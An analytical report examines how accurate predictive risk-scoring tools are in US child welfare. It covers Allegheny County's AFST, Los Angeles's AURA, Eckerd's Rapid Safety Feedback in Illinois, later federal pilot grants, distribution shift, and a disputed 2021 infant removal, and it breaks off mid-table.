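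The AUC also does not measure whether a score means the same thing for different groups. In the corrected version 1 test, about 50 percent of Black children with a score of 20 were later removed, compared with 30 percent of White children with that score. A White child with a 20 had roughly the same removal risk as a Black child with an 18. The tool overestimated White children's risk of removal relative to Black children's, though unequal treatment after the investigation could produce the same gap. Vaithianathan and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction in version 2.

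All of these AUCs come from screened-in reports, which leaves out about half of the reports the tool scores. Chouldechova and colleagues mention preliminary analyses in which the models still did well on one group of screened-out children, those who were reported again soon afterwards and then investigated. The county's technical documents give no AUC for the model launched in July 2019.

### Why a respectable AUC allows many false alarms

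The AUC compares one child who had the outcome with one who did not. At a hotline, children without the outcome greatly outnumber the others, and the AUC ignores by how much. The odds that a flag is right depend on this imbalance:

odds that a flag is right = b / (1 − b) × sensitivity / false positive rate

The corrected copy of version 1 flagged 54 percent of the children who were removed (its sensitivity) and 20 percent of those who were not (its false positive rate), so a flag multiplied the odds of removal by 2.7. With a base rate of 13 percent, meaning that 13 percent of children were removed, about 29 percent of flags would be right. Deaths and critical injuries affected about 1 in 1,000 children in the version 1 data. A flag with the same sensitivity and false positive rate for those outcomes would be right about once in 370 times.

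Los Angeles County's Department of Children and Family Services worked with the software company SAS on Project AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), which scored children for the likelihood of a "tragic outcome". The pilot ended in October 2014. Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the Office of Child Protection, described the results in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics*, a report to the county's Board of Supervisors dated 4 May 2017. According to Nash (2017), the tool correctly detected 171 cases at the highest risk and produced 3,829 false positives, which means that 4.3 percent of its flags were correct.

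The two counts add up to 4,000, which suggests that the test examined a list of fixed length, such as the 4,000 highest scores. Nash does not give the number of children scored or the number of tragic outcomes the tool missed. Without those figures, nobody can calculate AURA's sensitivity, false positive rate or AUC.

NCCPR's *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017), a blog post from an advocacy group that opposes such tools, calls the result a "95 percent false positive rate". That figure is the share of flags that were wrong, whereas the false positive rate is the share of children without a tragic outcome who were flagged. If the county had scored 100,000 children, the 3,829 wrong flags would give a false positive rate of about 4 percent.

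A very good model could have produced AURA's result. Suppose that 5 children in 1,000 suffer a tragic outcome, and a tool flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the others. Its AUC would be about 0.93 if the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width. It would flag 4 of the 5 children and about 100 of the other 995, so fewer than 4 percent of its flags would be right. The AFST has a much higher share of correct flags largely because it predicts removal, which is far more common than death or serious injury.

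Nash objected that so many false positives could overwhelm the agency. How serious that is depends on what a flag triggers, because 4,000 offers of help are easier to justify than 4,000 compulsory investigations. Los Angeles abandoned AURA and later piloted a risk stratification model at three offices. The pilot was in its fourth year when Los Angeles County DCFS published *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024).

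### How accurate the checklists were

Los Angeles went on using the SDM checklist, for which Nash reports more complete results. They come from a 2014 study by Dankert and Johnson of the Children's Research Center, the organisation that developed SDM. It followed investigated families in California for 18 months. The AFST's developers later divided their own test records into groups of similar relative size to compare the tools:

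| Risk level | Share of cases (SDM / AFST) | SDM: removed within 18 months | AFST version 1: removed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% / 24% | 1.5% | 2% |
| Moderate | 45% / 44% | 4.4% | 6% |
| High | 23% / 25% | 8.8% | 16% |
| Very high | 7% / 7% | 13.4% | 36% |

The developers found that removal was 23 times as common in the AFST's very high group as in its low group, compared with 9 times for the SDM checklist. They had no AUC for SDM, but a rough calculation from the group sizes and removal rates gives about 0.68 for SDM and 0.74 for the AFST with its scores grouped into four levels.

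The AFST's lead in predicting removal is probably real, though less certain than the ratios suggest. The tools scored different populations over different periods, and the AFST figures predate the correction of the split. The AFST was also built to predict removal, while the SDM risk assessment was built to predict whether a family would come back to the agency's attention, and SDM does better on that outcome. In California, 49.4 percent of very high-risk families had another investigation within 18 months, compared with 16.9 percent of low-risk families, a ratio of 2.9. In Allegheny County, 46.8 percent of the AFST's top band and 29.7 percent of its bottom band had another report within two years, a ratio of 1.6. The AFST's top band is much larger, but SDM's ratio is still about 2.7 when its top two levels are merged.

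The AFST's developers also compared the model with simple rules. One rule marked a report as high risk if anyone named on it had at least two reports in the past year. It covered 21 percent of reports, and 15 percent of those ended in removal, compared with 27 percent of the same share of reports with the highest AFST scores. Another rule marked reports that involved a child under seven and at least one recent report. The removal rate was 14 percent for that group and 31 percent for an equally large group selected using the model. These comparisons use the same target and the same county, so they are better evidence for the AFST than the comparison with California.

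A separate Los Angeles analysis of the SDM checklist has the opposite gap from AURA's because it examined only cases that had ended in a critical incident, a near-fatality or a death. Among the children who died, 142 had a high or very high score and 112 had a low or moderate one. These counts give a rough idea of how many deaths the checklist would have missed, but they don't show how many other families it would have flagged. Several caseworkers told Nash's office that they filled in the checklist to document decisions they had already made, so some scores may reflect the worker's judgment more than they informed it.

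### How accurate the screeners were without a score

Allegheny County had no checklist to replace, so the AFST should be compared with the county's own staff. Staff were not asked to estimate the probability of removal, but their accuracy can be roughly estimated by treating each decision to screen in as a flag. Before the AFST, they screened in 48 percent of GPS referrals. The removal rate was 13 percent for screened-in children and 5 percent for the others. Staff had therefore screened in about 71 percent of the children who were later removed and 46 percent of those who were not.

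The AFST's top two bands contained 51 percent of reports and, by the rates in the band table, about 83 percent of removals. That share of removals is roughly 12 percentage points higher than the share staff caught at a similar workload. Some of the difference arises because the tool flagged more reports and was tested on records used to fit the model. But a screen-in can itself lead to a removal, so the comparison also overstates how well staff predicted removals. The sizes of these opposing biases are unknown.

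The county makes the same case in its FAQ, using the highest and lowest scores. Staff had screened out one in four of the children whom the model rated highest, and nine in ten of those screened out were reported again. Of the highest-rated children whom staff screened in, half went into foster care. Staff had also screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, only 1 percent of which led to a placement. (The band table gives 24 percent for the low band, so the FAQ must be using another definition of low risk.) These figures suggest that staff overlooked useful information in the records. They don't establish that the screened-out children came to harm, because the nine-in-ten figure counts only new reports.

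A tool also has no single level of human accuracy to beat. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* notes that caseworkers vary widely in their impressions of a family's risk. Staff are also looking for something other than likely removals. A screener may send an investigator because a toddler is alone in the house tonight. If the parents return, the family gets help and the child is not removed, that decision counts as a false alarm in the comparison with removals.

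### Does a tool only need to beat current practice?

In defense of the AFST, the county argues in its FAQ that early models should be judged on their improvement over previous practice. The ethicists who reviewed the tool before launch also weighed it against the existing process. The argument has force because an agency can't avoid deciding which reports to investigate, and if it rejects a tool for making mistakes, it still relies on staff who make mistakes too. Chouldechova and colleagues add that decades of research have generally found statistical predictions more accurate than expert ones.

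The development tests support a narrow version of this defence, which is that the AFST ranks children by their risk of removal better than simple rules, and probably better than unaided staff. But the tool doesn't replace staff, so the relevant comparison is between screeners with a score and screeners without one, and tests on old reports don't provide it. A score helps only if screeners use it, and even a less accurate one can help if it contains information they lack. The AFST's scores may well contain such information, because Chouldechova and colleagues found no clear association between them and the risk and safety ratings that staff entered beforehand. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (January 2026), Haim and Vaithianathan still describe the evidence on how such tools affect real-world practice as limited.

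A tool can make fewer mistakes overall than current practice but more mistakes about families in unusual circumstances, who are too few to affect the average. Doing better than an overstretched hotline is also a low standard, and the county could also have compared the AFST with a locally tested checklist or with allowing more time for each call.

The FAQ also describes the new model as "better than digital mammography in asymptomatic women", presumably referring to the AUC. Even if this is correct, no test can establish whether a family that was never investigated was safe, whereas a biopsy can establish whether a woman has cancer.

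### What a random split assumes

A random split puts reports from the same months into both the training and the test data. The same law applied to both sets, the same staff handled them, and the same offices supplied the records. The resulting AUC estimates the tool's accuracy on other reports made under those conditions. It applies to future families only if the relationship between their records and their outcomes stays the same, which a random split cannot test.

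The choice of outcome makes the assumption harder to meet, because developers have to wait two years to learn whether each child was removed. Even a new model is therefore trained on reports at least two years old. The newest reports used for version 1 dated from April 2014, 28 months before the tool went into use. Version 2 went into use in November 2018, and its newest reports dated from July 2014. At the end of 2014, after all of these reports were made, Pennsylvania expanded the group of people who must report suspected abuse, which brought in more calls.

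The test records were chosen at random, but all of them were more complete than the records the software would find during a live call. According to the county's FAQ, data entry for the research records was complete and finalised, and the developers had no snapshots of how much was on file while a screener was still handling a report. For some fields, the first release looked in finished tables for information that was still in temporary ones at that stage of a call.

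## Whether accuracy carries over to other places and later years

A test on a random split of old reports can't show how a model will perform in another county, or in the same county five years later. Such a test doesn't establish external validity, which is the degree to which a result holds for people, places and times other than those studied. The main threat to external validity is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to.

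### Three ways the data can change

Let X be everything in a family's records and Y the target outcome. Three quantities can differ between the old data and the new:

- P(X), the mix of families that callers report
- P(Y), the base rate
- P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome for families with a given set of records

The base rate can change only if the mix of families changes, the risk for families with the same records changes, or both.

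A change in P(X), the mix of families reported, can lower a model's AUC even when every predicted risk remains correct. Suppose a county receives reports about only two kinds of family. Children in families with no agency history have a 5 percent risk of removal, those in families with a long history have a 40 percent risk, and a model predicts both figures exactly. If the two groups of children are the same size, the AUC is 0.75. If nine in ten of the children come from families with a long history, the AUC is 0.57, because AUC compares children who were removed with children who were not, and most of those pairs now have the same predicted risk. A poor AUC in a new place therefore doesn't prove that the model's weights are wrong there.

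A change in the base rate has the opposite effect. Suppose removals fall from 10 percent of children to 5 percent, while removed children still have the same kinds of records as before and so do the others. A correct prediction of 30 percent then has to come down. The adjustment works on odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

= (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.203

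Odds of 0.203 correspond to a probability of about 17 percent, but an unadjusted model will still give 30 percent. The error won't show up in its AUC, because the children are still ranked in the same order.

Staff may not notice a drop in accuracy, because their workload could stay almost the same. At a base rate of 13 percent, the corrected copy of AFST version 1 flagged about 24 percent of all children, and about 29 percent of those flags were right. If the base rate halved and nothing else changed, it would still flag 22 percent of children, but only 16 percent of the flags would be right.

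A change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given what is recorded about a family, reduces accuracy the most because it makes the model's weights wrong. When Pennsylvania expanded the group of people who must report suspected abuse, an earlier report in a family's file may have become weaker evidence of danger, since more people were calling because the law required it. A model fitted to older reports would then give too much weight to that history and rank some families too high. Lowering every prediction by the same amount would not fix this, because the families would stay in the same order.

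*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a paper on machine learning in general, separates changes in the population from changes in how a data system records it. A child protection model works from recorded data, so its inputs can change while the families stay the same. For example, if software stops matching parents to their jail records, the parents appear to have spent no time in jail. This distinction is useful for understanding what went wrong in Illinois.

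### From Tampa to Illinois

Between 2009 and 2011, nine children under three died from maltreatment in Hillsborough County, Florida, which includes Tampa. Eckerd Kids, a children's services nonprofit, took over the county's child welfare system in July 2012. Lindert (2016), Eckerd's senior quality director, testified to a congressional subcommittee in *The Heroin Epidemic and Parental Substance Abuse* that staff reviewed the nine deaths and all 1,500 open cases in the county. They then identified the casework practices they thought could prevent a death, such as better safety planning and more frequent home visits.

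Eckerd hired Mindshare Technology, a Tampa software company, to find incoming cases that resembled the earlier deaths so that these could be examined first. The prioritised cases often combined a child under three, a parent's partner in the home, abuse across generations and a history of substance abuse. Eckerd called the whole process Rapid Safety Feedback and launched it in January 2013. Reviewers read each selected file independently. If they found a problem, they met the caseworker and supervisor the same day, and they followed the case until the risk had gone, the case had closed or the child had turned three.

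Lindert reported no maltreatment deaths in the population Eckerd served during the following three years. This is weak evidence that the model worked. Eckerd got the contract because the county had had an unusually high number of deaths, and a run of rare events like that tends to end even if nobody intervenes. Eckerd had also reviewed every open case and coached the staff, so the model was only one of several changes.

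The record is also disputed. Sunshine State News' *Illinois Dumps George Sheldon's 'Failed' Predictive Analytics Program* (2017) reports that the *Chicago Tribune*, whose investigation it draws on heavily, found at least five children who died under Eckerd's supervision in 2015 and 2016. Eckerd replied that four died of natural causes or in accidents related to unsafe sleep. The fifth death was an alleged homicide of a foster child who had not received a Rapid Safety Feedback assessment.

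By May 2016, Eckerd and Mindshare were preparing to use the process in Oklahoma, Maine, Alaska, Illinois and Connecticut. Lindert said each place would have its own way of identifying high-risk cases, so the model Illinois received may have differed from Florida's. It is unclear how much of the Florida model Mindshare kept.

In Hillsborough, the process covered families whose cases Eckerd managed, while the sheriff's office handled investigations. In Illinois, the software scored children named in abuse allegations to the state hotline, a much broader group in which deaths are probably rarer.

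The results became public in December 2017. Sunshine State News, citing the *Tribune*, reported that the software gave more than 4,100 Illinois children at least a 90 percent probability of death or serious injury. It gave 369 of them, all under nine, a probability of 100 percent. The state's Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) had said the scores covered the next two years. Caseworkers testified that the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed them.

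Meanwhile, some children who had not received a high score died. Semaj Crosby, aged 17 months, was found dead under a couch in April 2017 after at least ten DCFS investigations. Itachi Boyle, aged 22 months, died a month later after eight investigations into his home. Both families had been receiving services meant to keep the children at home. Beverly Walker, the department's new director, ended the $366,000 risk-scoring program because it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017).

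### What the Illinois numbers can show

The scores can't have been calibrated probabilities. If they had been, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children who scored 90 or above would have died or been seriously injured within two years. Eckerd Connects, as the nonprofit had renamed itself, said it had analysed more than 150,000 cases, so those 3,690 children alone would be about 2.5 percent of the total. In the Allegheny data, about 1 child in 1,000 died or was critically injured. The definitions and time periods differ, but not by enough to explain a 25-fold gap.

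It is much harder to tell whether the scores ranked children well. Suppose that 150 of the 150,000 children died or were critically injured, and that the 4,100 highest scores included half of them. The risk in that group would be about 18 times the average, which is an impressive result. The software would still have missed 75 children, some of whose cases would have made the news, and more than 98 percent of its alerts would have been false. Walker's remark that the software wasn't predicting "any of the bad cases" is strong evidence against the ranking if it was literally true. Testing it would require the scores of all the children who died or were critically injured, but the published accounts discuss only a few.

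Eckerd said in its defence that the scores measured how closely a child matched past cases of death and severe harm, and were never probabilities. It said the wording on the Illinois portal was "confusing" until Eckerd corrected it. This would explain the calibration failure, but a resemblance score is of limited use in deciding how urgently to act, because most children who closely resemble a past victim will come to no serious harm. The traits they share, such as being very young and living with a parent's partner, are far more common than deaths. The defence also fits poorly with how others had understood the product. In a description of the Florida program that Lindert attached to his own testimony, a federal commission wrote that the models quantified the likelihood of a life-threatening episode.

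Eckerd also pointed out that the 4,100 cases made up less than 3 percent of those analysed. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool* puts them at about 2 percent of the children assessed. This partly answers the complaint about the volume of alerts, but not the complaint about what the numbers meant. Eckerd added that only trained reviewers, not frontline caseworkers, should have seen the scores.

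Faulty records probably contributed. The *Tribune* found data-entry errors in two of the cases that ended in a death, and the software often failed to connect investigations of one child with those of siblings or other adults in the home, according to the Associated Press. Eckerd said that DCFS had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied. The department also considered seeking a change in the law so it could keep records of unproven allegations. If Illinois had been deleting records that Florida kept, the software could have had almost no history for a family that had been investigated many times. That might help explain the low scores of children whom investigators had visited eight or ten times, although nobody has published the inputs for those cases.

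Accuracy was only one reason for the cancellation. DCFS had given Eckerd and Mindshare the work without competitive bidding under Walker's predecessor, George Sheldon, who had worked with Eckerd in Florida. Two inspectors general concluded that classifying the arrangement as a grant was mismanagement. Walker kept one part of the program, Eckerd's training in case analysis, which a team of 15 staff and three supervisors went on using to review about 2,700 families.

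### Results from other states

Eckerd, whose customers included Illinois, said in 2017 that agencies in Ohio, Indiana, Maine, Louisiana, Tennessee, Connecticut and Oklahoma were using variants of the program.

*Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), published in *Child Abuse & Neglect*, evaluated a statewide implementation over several years. The model identified children at high risk of repeat maltreatment. The researchers compared high-risk children whose investigators received extra review and coaching with high-risk children who received the usual service, and counted severe physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect within the next 12 months. The process did not reduce such maltreatment (the odds ratio was 1.05, and a value below 1 would have indicated a reduction).

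The study tested the whole process, so its result can't distinguish a poor model from ineffective coaching. Even if the model selected the right children, the result could look the same if the reviews didn't change what happened to them. The researchers suggest that maltreatment up to a year later may be too remote an outcome for a process designed to improve the investigation itself. That is fair, but agencies bought the program to prevent severe harm.

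*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on differences between places. It analyses 1,028,074 investigations in 121 counties across eight states, including Illinois, that adopted predictive models for use during investigations between 2016 and 2019. Rapid Safety Feedback was the tool in 116 of the counties, and five large New York counties used others. Eiermann writes that by this stage Rapid Safety Feedback predicted another confirmed case of maltreatment within 12 months and flagged children who scored above 50 percent. That outcome differs from the deaths that inspired the program, so evidence about Rapid Safety Feedback from one state may concern a different model from the one used in another.

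Eiermann compared investigations in the year after each county adopted its tool with similar ones from the year before. He matched them exactly on county, race, gender, type of allegation and history of confirmed maltreatment, and approximately on the child's age and the month of the report. He then used regression to adjust for changes in poverty, funding and workload. He left out counties that never adopted a tool, because they differed in too many ways from those that did.

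After the tools were adopted, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment, normally about one in five, fell by 0.8 percentage points. Among the tenth of children with the highest estimated risk, it rose by 2.1 points. Later confirmations within 12 months rose by 1.3 points, though Eiermann urges caution about attributing this rise to the tools because of doubts raised by his placebo tests, which moved the adoption date back a year.

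The effects varied from county to county, but he could not explain why. The size of the effect was not significantly associated with county population, the share of children investigated, poverty, income, the minority share of the population or funding. He suggests that caseworkers in different offices may use the scores differently. Some of the variation is likely to be noise. An average county contributed about 8,500 investigations. If half came before adoption and half after, chance alone would typically shift the county's estimate by about 0.9 points, roughly the size of the overall effect.

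Eiermann did not test whether the scores were accurate. The vendors' scores were proprietary, so he built substitutes. He paired each county that had a tool with the most similar county that had none, then fitted a model to records from the counties without tools. His risk groups therefore depend on the assumption that a model fitted in one county works in another. The results also exclude smaller counties, because the federal data do not identify counties with fewer than 1,000 reports a year. Officials in small rural counties would be the most tempted to use a model built elsewhere. He could study 121 of the 335 counties that had such scores during investigations.

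### Rebuilding a model on local records

An agency can copy a tool's method without copying its weights. Oregon did this with its Safety at Screening Tool, which Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Report* describes as procedurally based on the AFST, with modifications and an added statistical correction for racial bias. The AFST's developers likewise used Colorado records to fit separate models for Douglas and Larimer counties.

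Refitting deals with the most serious kind of shift because it uses local data to estimate what each record implies about the local outcome. It also forces developers to find out which fields exist, since many places have no exact equivalent of Allegheny's linked jail and behavioural health records. But refitting to local removals reproduces local habits of removing children, so a model that predicts removal accurately in two states may be measuring different things in each.

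Oregon replaced its tool with the manual SDM checklist on 30 June 2022. Agency spokesman Jake Sunderland told Willamette Week (*Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk*, 2022) that the agency made the change because it could not combine the two. SDM uses information specific to each family, he said, while the tool's score came from aggregate child welfare data. He denied that racially biased results or recent media coverage had influenced the decision.

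Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had raised concerns about racial bias and welcomed the decision as a response to them, according to PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the official one, which is not entirely convincing on technical grounds, because a screener's form can show a statistical score beside a checklist even if the score can't be one of the checklist's items. Neither explanation is about predictive accuracy, so the decision is poor evidence about whether the method from Pennsylvania stayed accurate in Oregon.

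*Machine Learning in Children's Services* (2020) tested locally built models more directly. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre, worked with four local authorities in England to build models for their own records. Before they began, the researchers set a minimum average precision of 65 percent. Average precision is the share of flags that are right, averaged over different thresholds. No model reached the minimum. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and about six in ten of their flags were wrong.

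The English result is consistent with the AFST's AUC of about 0.75, because precision also depends on the base rate. The AFST's high-risk flag would also have missed a 65 percent precision threshold, since 47.6 percent of the reports it flagged in the version 2 test ended in a removal. The conclusions differed partly because the English researchers committed to a level of accuracy they thought a useful tool should reach, while Allegheny judged its tool mainly by whether it improved on previous practice.

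Local testing also needs enough local outcomes. Suppose a small agency tests a model on 550 children, 50 of whom were later removed. If the model's true AUC is 0.75, the 95 percent confidence interval will run from about 0.67 to 0.83, which is too wide to tell a tool as good as the AFST from one that is much worse. A small agency can borrow a model from a larger place instead of fitting one to so few cases, but it will still have too few cases to find out whether the borrowed model works.

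### Later years in the same place

Developers can test for change over time before launch by holding back the most recent reports instead of a random selection. For example, they could fit a model to reports from 2010 to 2012 and test it on those from 2013 and 2014, which would imitate, in a milder form, the shift to newer reports after launch. The random splits used for the AFST can't show whether accuracy was already declining within the development period.

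The pandemic would have been a severe test of whether a model stayed accurate as conditions changed. When schools closed in the spring of 2020, teachers lost daily contact with their pupils and made far fewer reports, so the mix of families reported to hotlines changed within weeks. Courts and agencies also had to change how they worked, which could have altered the chance of removal for families with the same records. Allegheny's technical documents give no accuracy figures from before or after the closures for the model the county was using at the time.

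The county could not have measured the effect quickly, because the two-year outcome for a report made in April 2020 was not complete until April 2022. While an agency waits, it can watch the inputs for unusual changes, but Leest and colleagues show that this can be misleading.

A common way to estimate a model's current accuracy without knowing the outcomes of new cases is to reweight old cases so that they resemble the new ones. Researchers tested this method on a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. They measured accuracy by the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cancellations caught. When they simulated customers who had become less active, the reweighted estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that accuracy hadn't changed. They then simulated a fault in the data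 system that set recorded activity to zero for half of the customers. The inputs again showed a fall in activity, but this time the reweighted estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

A hotline could face the same puzzle if its data suddenly showed parents spending fewer months in jail. The courts might have started jailing fewer people, or the link to the jail's database might have failed. If the link had failed, dangerous families would look safer than they were, and refitting the model would be the wrong response.

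Allegheny's developers were checking their inputs, since they dropped the mismatched benefit and behavioural health fields from version 2. Dropping those fields doesn't show how accurate version 1 was while it still received the data.

If only the base rate has shifted, the developers can correct the tool by adding a constant to every child's weighted sum z. For the example's fall from 10 to 5 percent, the constant is ln(9/19), or about −0.75. If what the records imply has changed, the developers must fit new weights to newer reports.

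Refitting a model on those newer reports has two problems. Outcomes take two years to observe, so a refitted removal model will always lag behind a sudden change. And if the old scores led screeners to close most low-scoring reports, the new data will include few investigated families of that kind, so the new model can repeat the old model's mistakes.

### Federal money for ten more jurisdictions

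The federal government is now encouraging more agencies to adopt predictive models. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, an issue brief published by the Administration for Children and Families on 5 March 2026, describes manual tools as having minimal predictive accuracy and automated models as more accurate and consistent. It also cites randomised and quasi-experimental studies as evidence that the models could improve child safety.

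Tools differ greatly in ways that such general claims leave out. One use the brief recommends is selecting cases for real-time quality assurance, as Rapid Safety Feedback did. The 2022 evaluation and Eiermann's comparison both examined that use across large areas, and neither found a reduction in later maltreatment.

In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families offered $6 million for pilot projects in predictive analytics. *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) says the money will help agencies develop models "tailored to local data and needs". StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the Muscogee (Creek) Nation and the District of Columbia. Each will receive roughly $600,000 for a three-year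 project due to begin on 30 September 2026. Some plan to use models to sort hotline calls, and others will work on foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork. Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma were on Eckerd's list of customers in 2017, so they have earlier experience to draw on.

The conditions appear in the funding notice, the Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). Recipients must test their models, and the notice lists validation among the expected activities. They must also monitor each model continuously, which includes three tasks relevant to distribution shift:

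- explaining how they will recalibrate the model by re-examining the weights of its variables
- setting risk thresholds and checking whether they suit the jurisdiction
- providing opportunities for staff to override the result

This is more than Illinois appears to have had. The threshold requirement is particularly useful because an agency that checks how often its flags are right would notice if the base rate halved. Applicants also had to submit a plan for evaluating the project and state what percentage of the grant they would spend on it.

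However, the program description and scoring criteria set no minimum accuracy. They don't specify a test on later reports, so an agency could satisfy the wording on validation with another random split of its data. They also don't require a comparison with the checklist already in use, an independent evaluator, a fixed schedule for checking accuracy or publication of the validation results, although recipients must share their findings and promote transparency.

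The scoring gave applicants little reason to do more. Of 120 possible points, 40 were for the organisation's experience and capacity and 10 for the evaluation plan. Applicants could earn another 10 by joining, or promising to join, A Home for Every Child, a federal initiative to raise the ratio of foster homes to children who need them. The project's approach counted for 25 points, shared among twelve items, and validation and recalibration were each part of one item.

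The funding rules may also make it difficult to test accuracy for different racial groups. The notice bars recipients, to the extent the law permits, from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, but the application instructions also include a request for experience in reducing bias. It is unclear whether recipients could spend the money on comparing error rates for Black and White children.

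If a hotline model goes live one year into a project and predicts removal within two years, its first complete outcomes will be available just as the grant ends in 2029. Before then, the evaluation could measure staff time, screening decisions and shorter-term outcomes, but it would have almost no evidence on whether the model's predictions were correct. Even after that, the Muscogee (Creek) Nation and other small jurisdictions may have too few outcomes to measure accuracy precisely.

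## Unusual circumstances the records do not show: the infant formula shortage

An agency with enough outcome data can eventually measure a tool's loss of accuracy across a whole county. Errors that affect only a few unusual families are harder to find because they barely change the averages. In these edge cases, the circumstances that matter most were rare in the development data or missing from it. In one much-discussed example, Allegheny County took a baby from her parents in November 2021 after the baby had stopped feeding. The parents said they had been struggling to find infant formula.

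### The Hackneys and their daughter

Andrew and Lauren Hackney lived with Andrew's mother near Pittsburgh. He has borderline intellectual functioning and a cognitive disorder caused by a stroke, and she has a mild intellectual disability and anxiety, according to Ward (2024), *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*. In the autumn of 2021, their seven-month-old daughter began refusing her bottles. *Not magic*, an Associated Press investigation by Ho and Burke, reports that the couple faced a formula shortage, drove to West Virginia to look for some and had to change brands. The baby didn't seem to like the new one.

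Their paediatrician first told them that babies can be fickle about feeding and suggested ways to bring back their daughter's appetite. They called again when her diapers were dry in the mornings and she cried without tears, and the doctor sent them to the emergency room, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. Ward takes the dates that follow from the lawsuit the parents later filed.

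| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October 2021 | UPMC Children's Hospital admits the girl with dehydration and malnutrition. She goes on refusing bottles and needs a feeding tube. |
| 8 November | The hospital transfers her to a nonprofit centre for medically fragile children. |
| 10 November | The county receives a report about the family from ChildLine, the state hotline. |
| 15 November | A county caseworker visits the centre and interviews the family. |
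| 17 November | A casework supervisor applies for emergency custody. |
| 18 November | The county takes the girl into foster care. |
| 7 December | She moves in with family friends, who become her foster parents. |

The caller told ChildLine that both parents and an aunt in the household had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand that the girl needed more frequent feeding. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* identifies the caller as a nurse. The supervisor wrote in her custody application that no adult in the home had recognised that the baby wasn't getting enough food.

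More than a year later, in February 2023, the girl was diagnosed with a disorder that can disrupt the sense of taste. Robin Frank, Andrew Hackney's lawyer at the time, told Ho and Burke about the diagnosis and said the girl was still struggling to eat in foster care.

The published accounts disagree about how the custody case ended. Ward reports that on 31 January 2024 a family court judge let the county seek a permanent placement with the foster parents, with a hearing on permanent custody due on 2 May. A WPXI report from about the same time describes the foster parents as already adopting the Hackneys' daughter, which is hard to reconcile with a pending hearing. WPXI's *Federal judge clears family's federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF*, from 2026, describes the foster family as having legal custody. Legal custody is a lesser status than adoption, which would have ended the Hackneys'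 parental rights.

The Hackneys sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors on 29 February 2024, alleging a conspiracy to end their parental rights because of their disabilities. On 31 March 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, but did not decide whether the allegations are true.

### What is known about the score

Nobody seriously disputes the hospital stay or the removal. Most of the other details come from the parents and their lawyers, because the county declines to discuss the case. Officials have also refused to tell the family what score, if any, the AFST gave their daughter. Ho and Burke report that running the tool is standard procedure for neglect allegations, so a score probably exists, but nobody outside the county can say whether it was high or wrong, or whether it had any effect.

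The main evidence that it did is a caseworker's alleged remark. Frank told ABA Journal that when the parents asked how to get their daughter back, the caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." Frank, their lawyer, was repeating what the parents said they had heard, and her account conflicts with the county's rule that investigators never see the score. If the caseworker did say it, she may have learned the score anyway, guessed it, or meant something else by "the machine".

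The advocacy group NCCPR argues in *The machine has labeled you as high-risk* (2023) that investigators can tell a family scored high from the order to rush out and visit. That inference is weak for a baby, because investigators visit every infant whatever the score. Marc Cherna, then director of the county's human services department, told Social Work Today that "we always have to lay eyes on babies and little ones."

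Cherna's remark also means the score probably made little difference to whether the county investigated. Once the investigation had begun, the supervisor's reasons for removal concerned feeding and disability, and staff could have decided on removal without any software. NCCPR (2026) expects the lawsuit to put the AFST on trial as well if the parties don't settle. But the claims that Ward and WPXI describe are about what caseworkers and supervisors did, and neither account of the suit mentions the tool.

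The parents suspect that their disabilities raised the score, and the US Justice Department also took up that question. Ho and Burke found that the AFST has at times counted whether anyone in a household received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities. It is unclear whether either parent received the benefit, or whether the version in use in November 2021 still counted it.

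### How scarce formula was

The county took the Hackneys' daughter three months before the best-known part of the formula shortage, which began in February 2022 when Abbott Nutrition recalled several powdered formulas and closed its factory in Sturgis, Michigan. Shelves were emptiest late that spring. But supplies were already patchy in 2021, and ABA Journal describes formula as scarce that autumn, so the parents' account is plausible.

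It is harder to tell how unusual the Hackneys' situation was. Neither ABA Journal nor Ho and Burke give figures for formula stock in Pittsburgh shops in October 2021, infants admitted to hospital with dehydration, or neglect reports about underfed babies.

The baby's taste disorder could also explain why she refused her bottles. If so, the shortage may have mattered only because it forced a change of brand, or not at all. The family's experience is therefore weak evidence that a shortage produced a wrong score. But neither explanation was in any government database when the hotline took the call, so the case is a realistic example of facts that could change the meaning of a neglect report without changing the family's records.

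### Four kinds of edge case

Edge cases differ in why the model handles them badly, and therefore in whether more data would help.

| Kind | Example | Would more records from the same years help? |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant fact with no field | A baby refuses a new brand of formula | No, because nobody recorded the fact |
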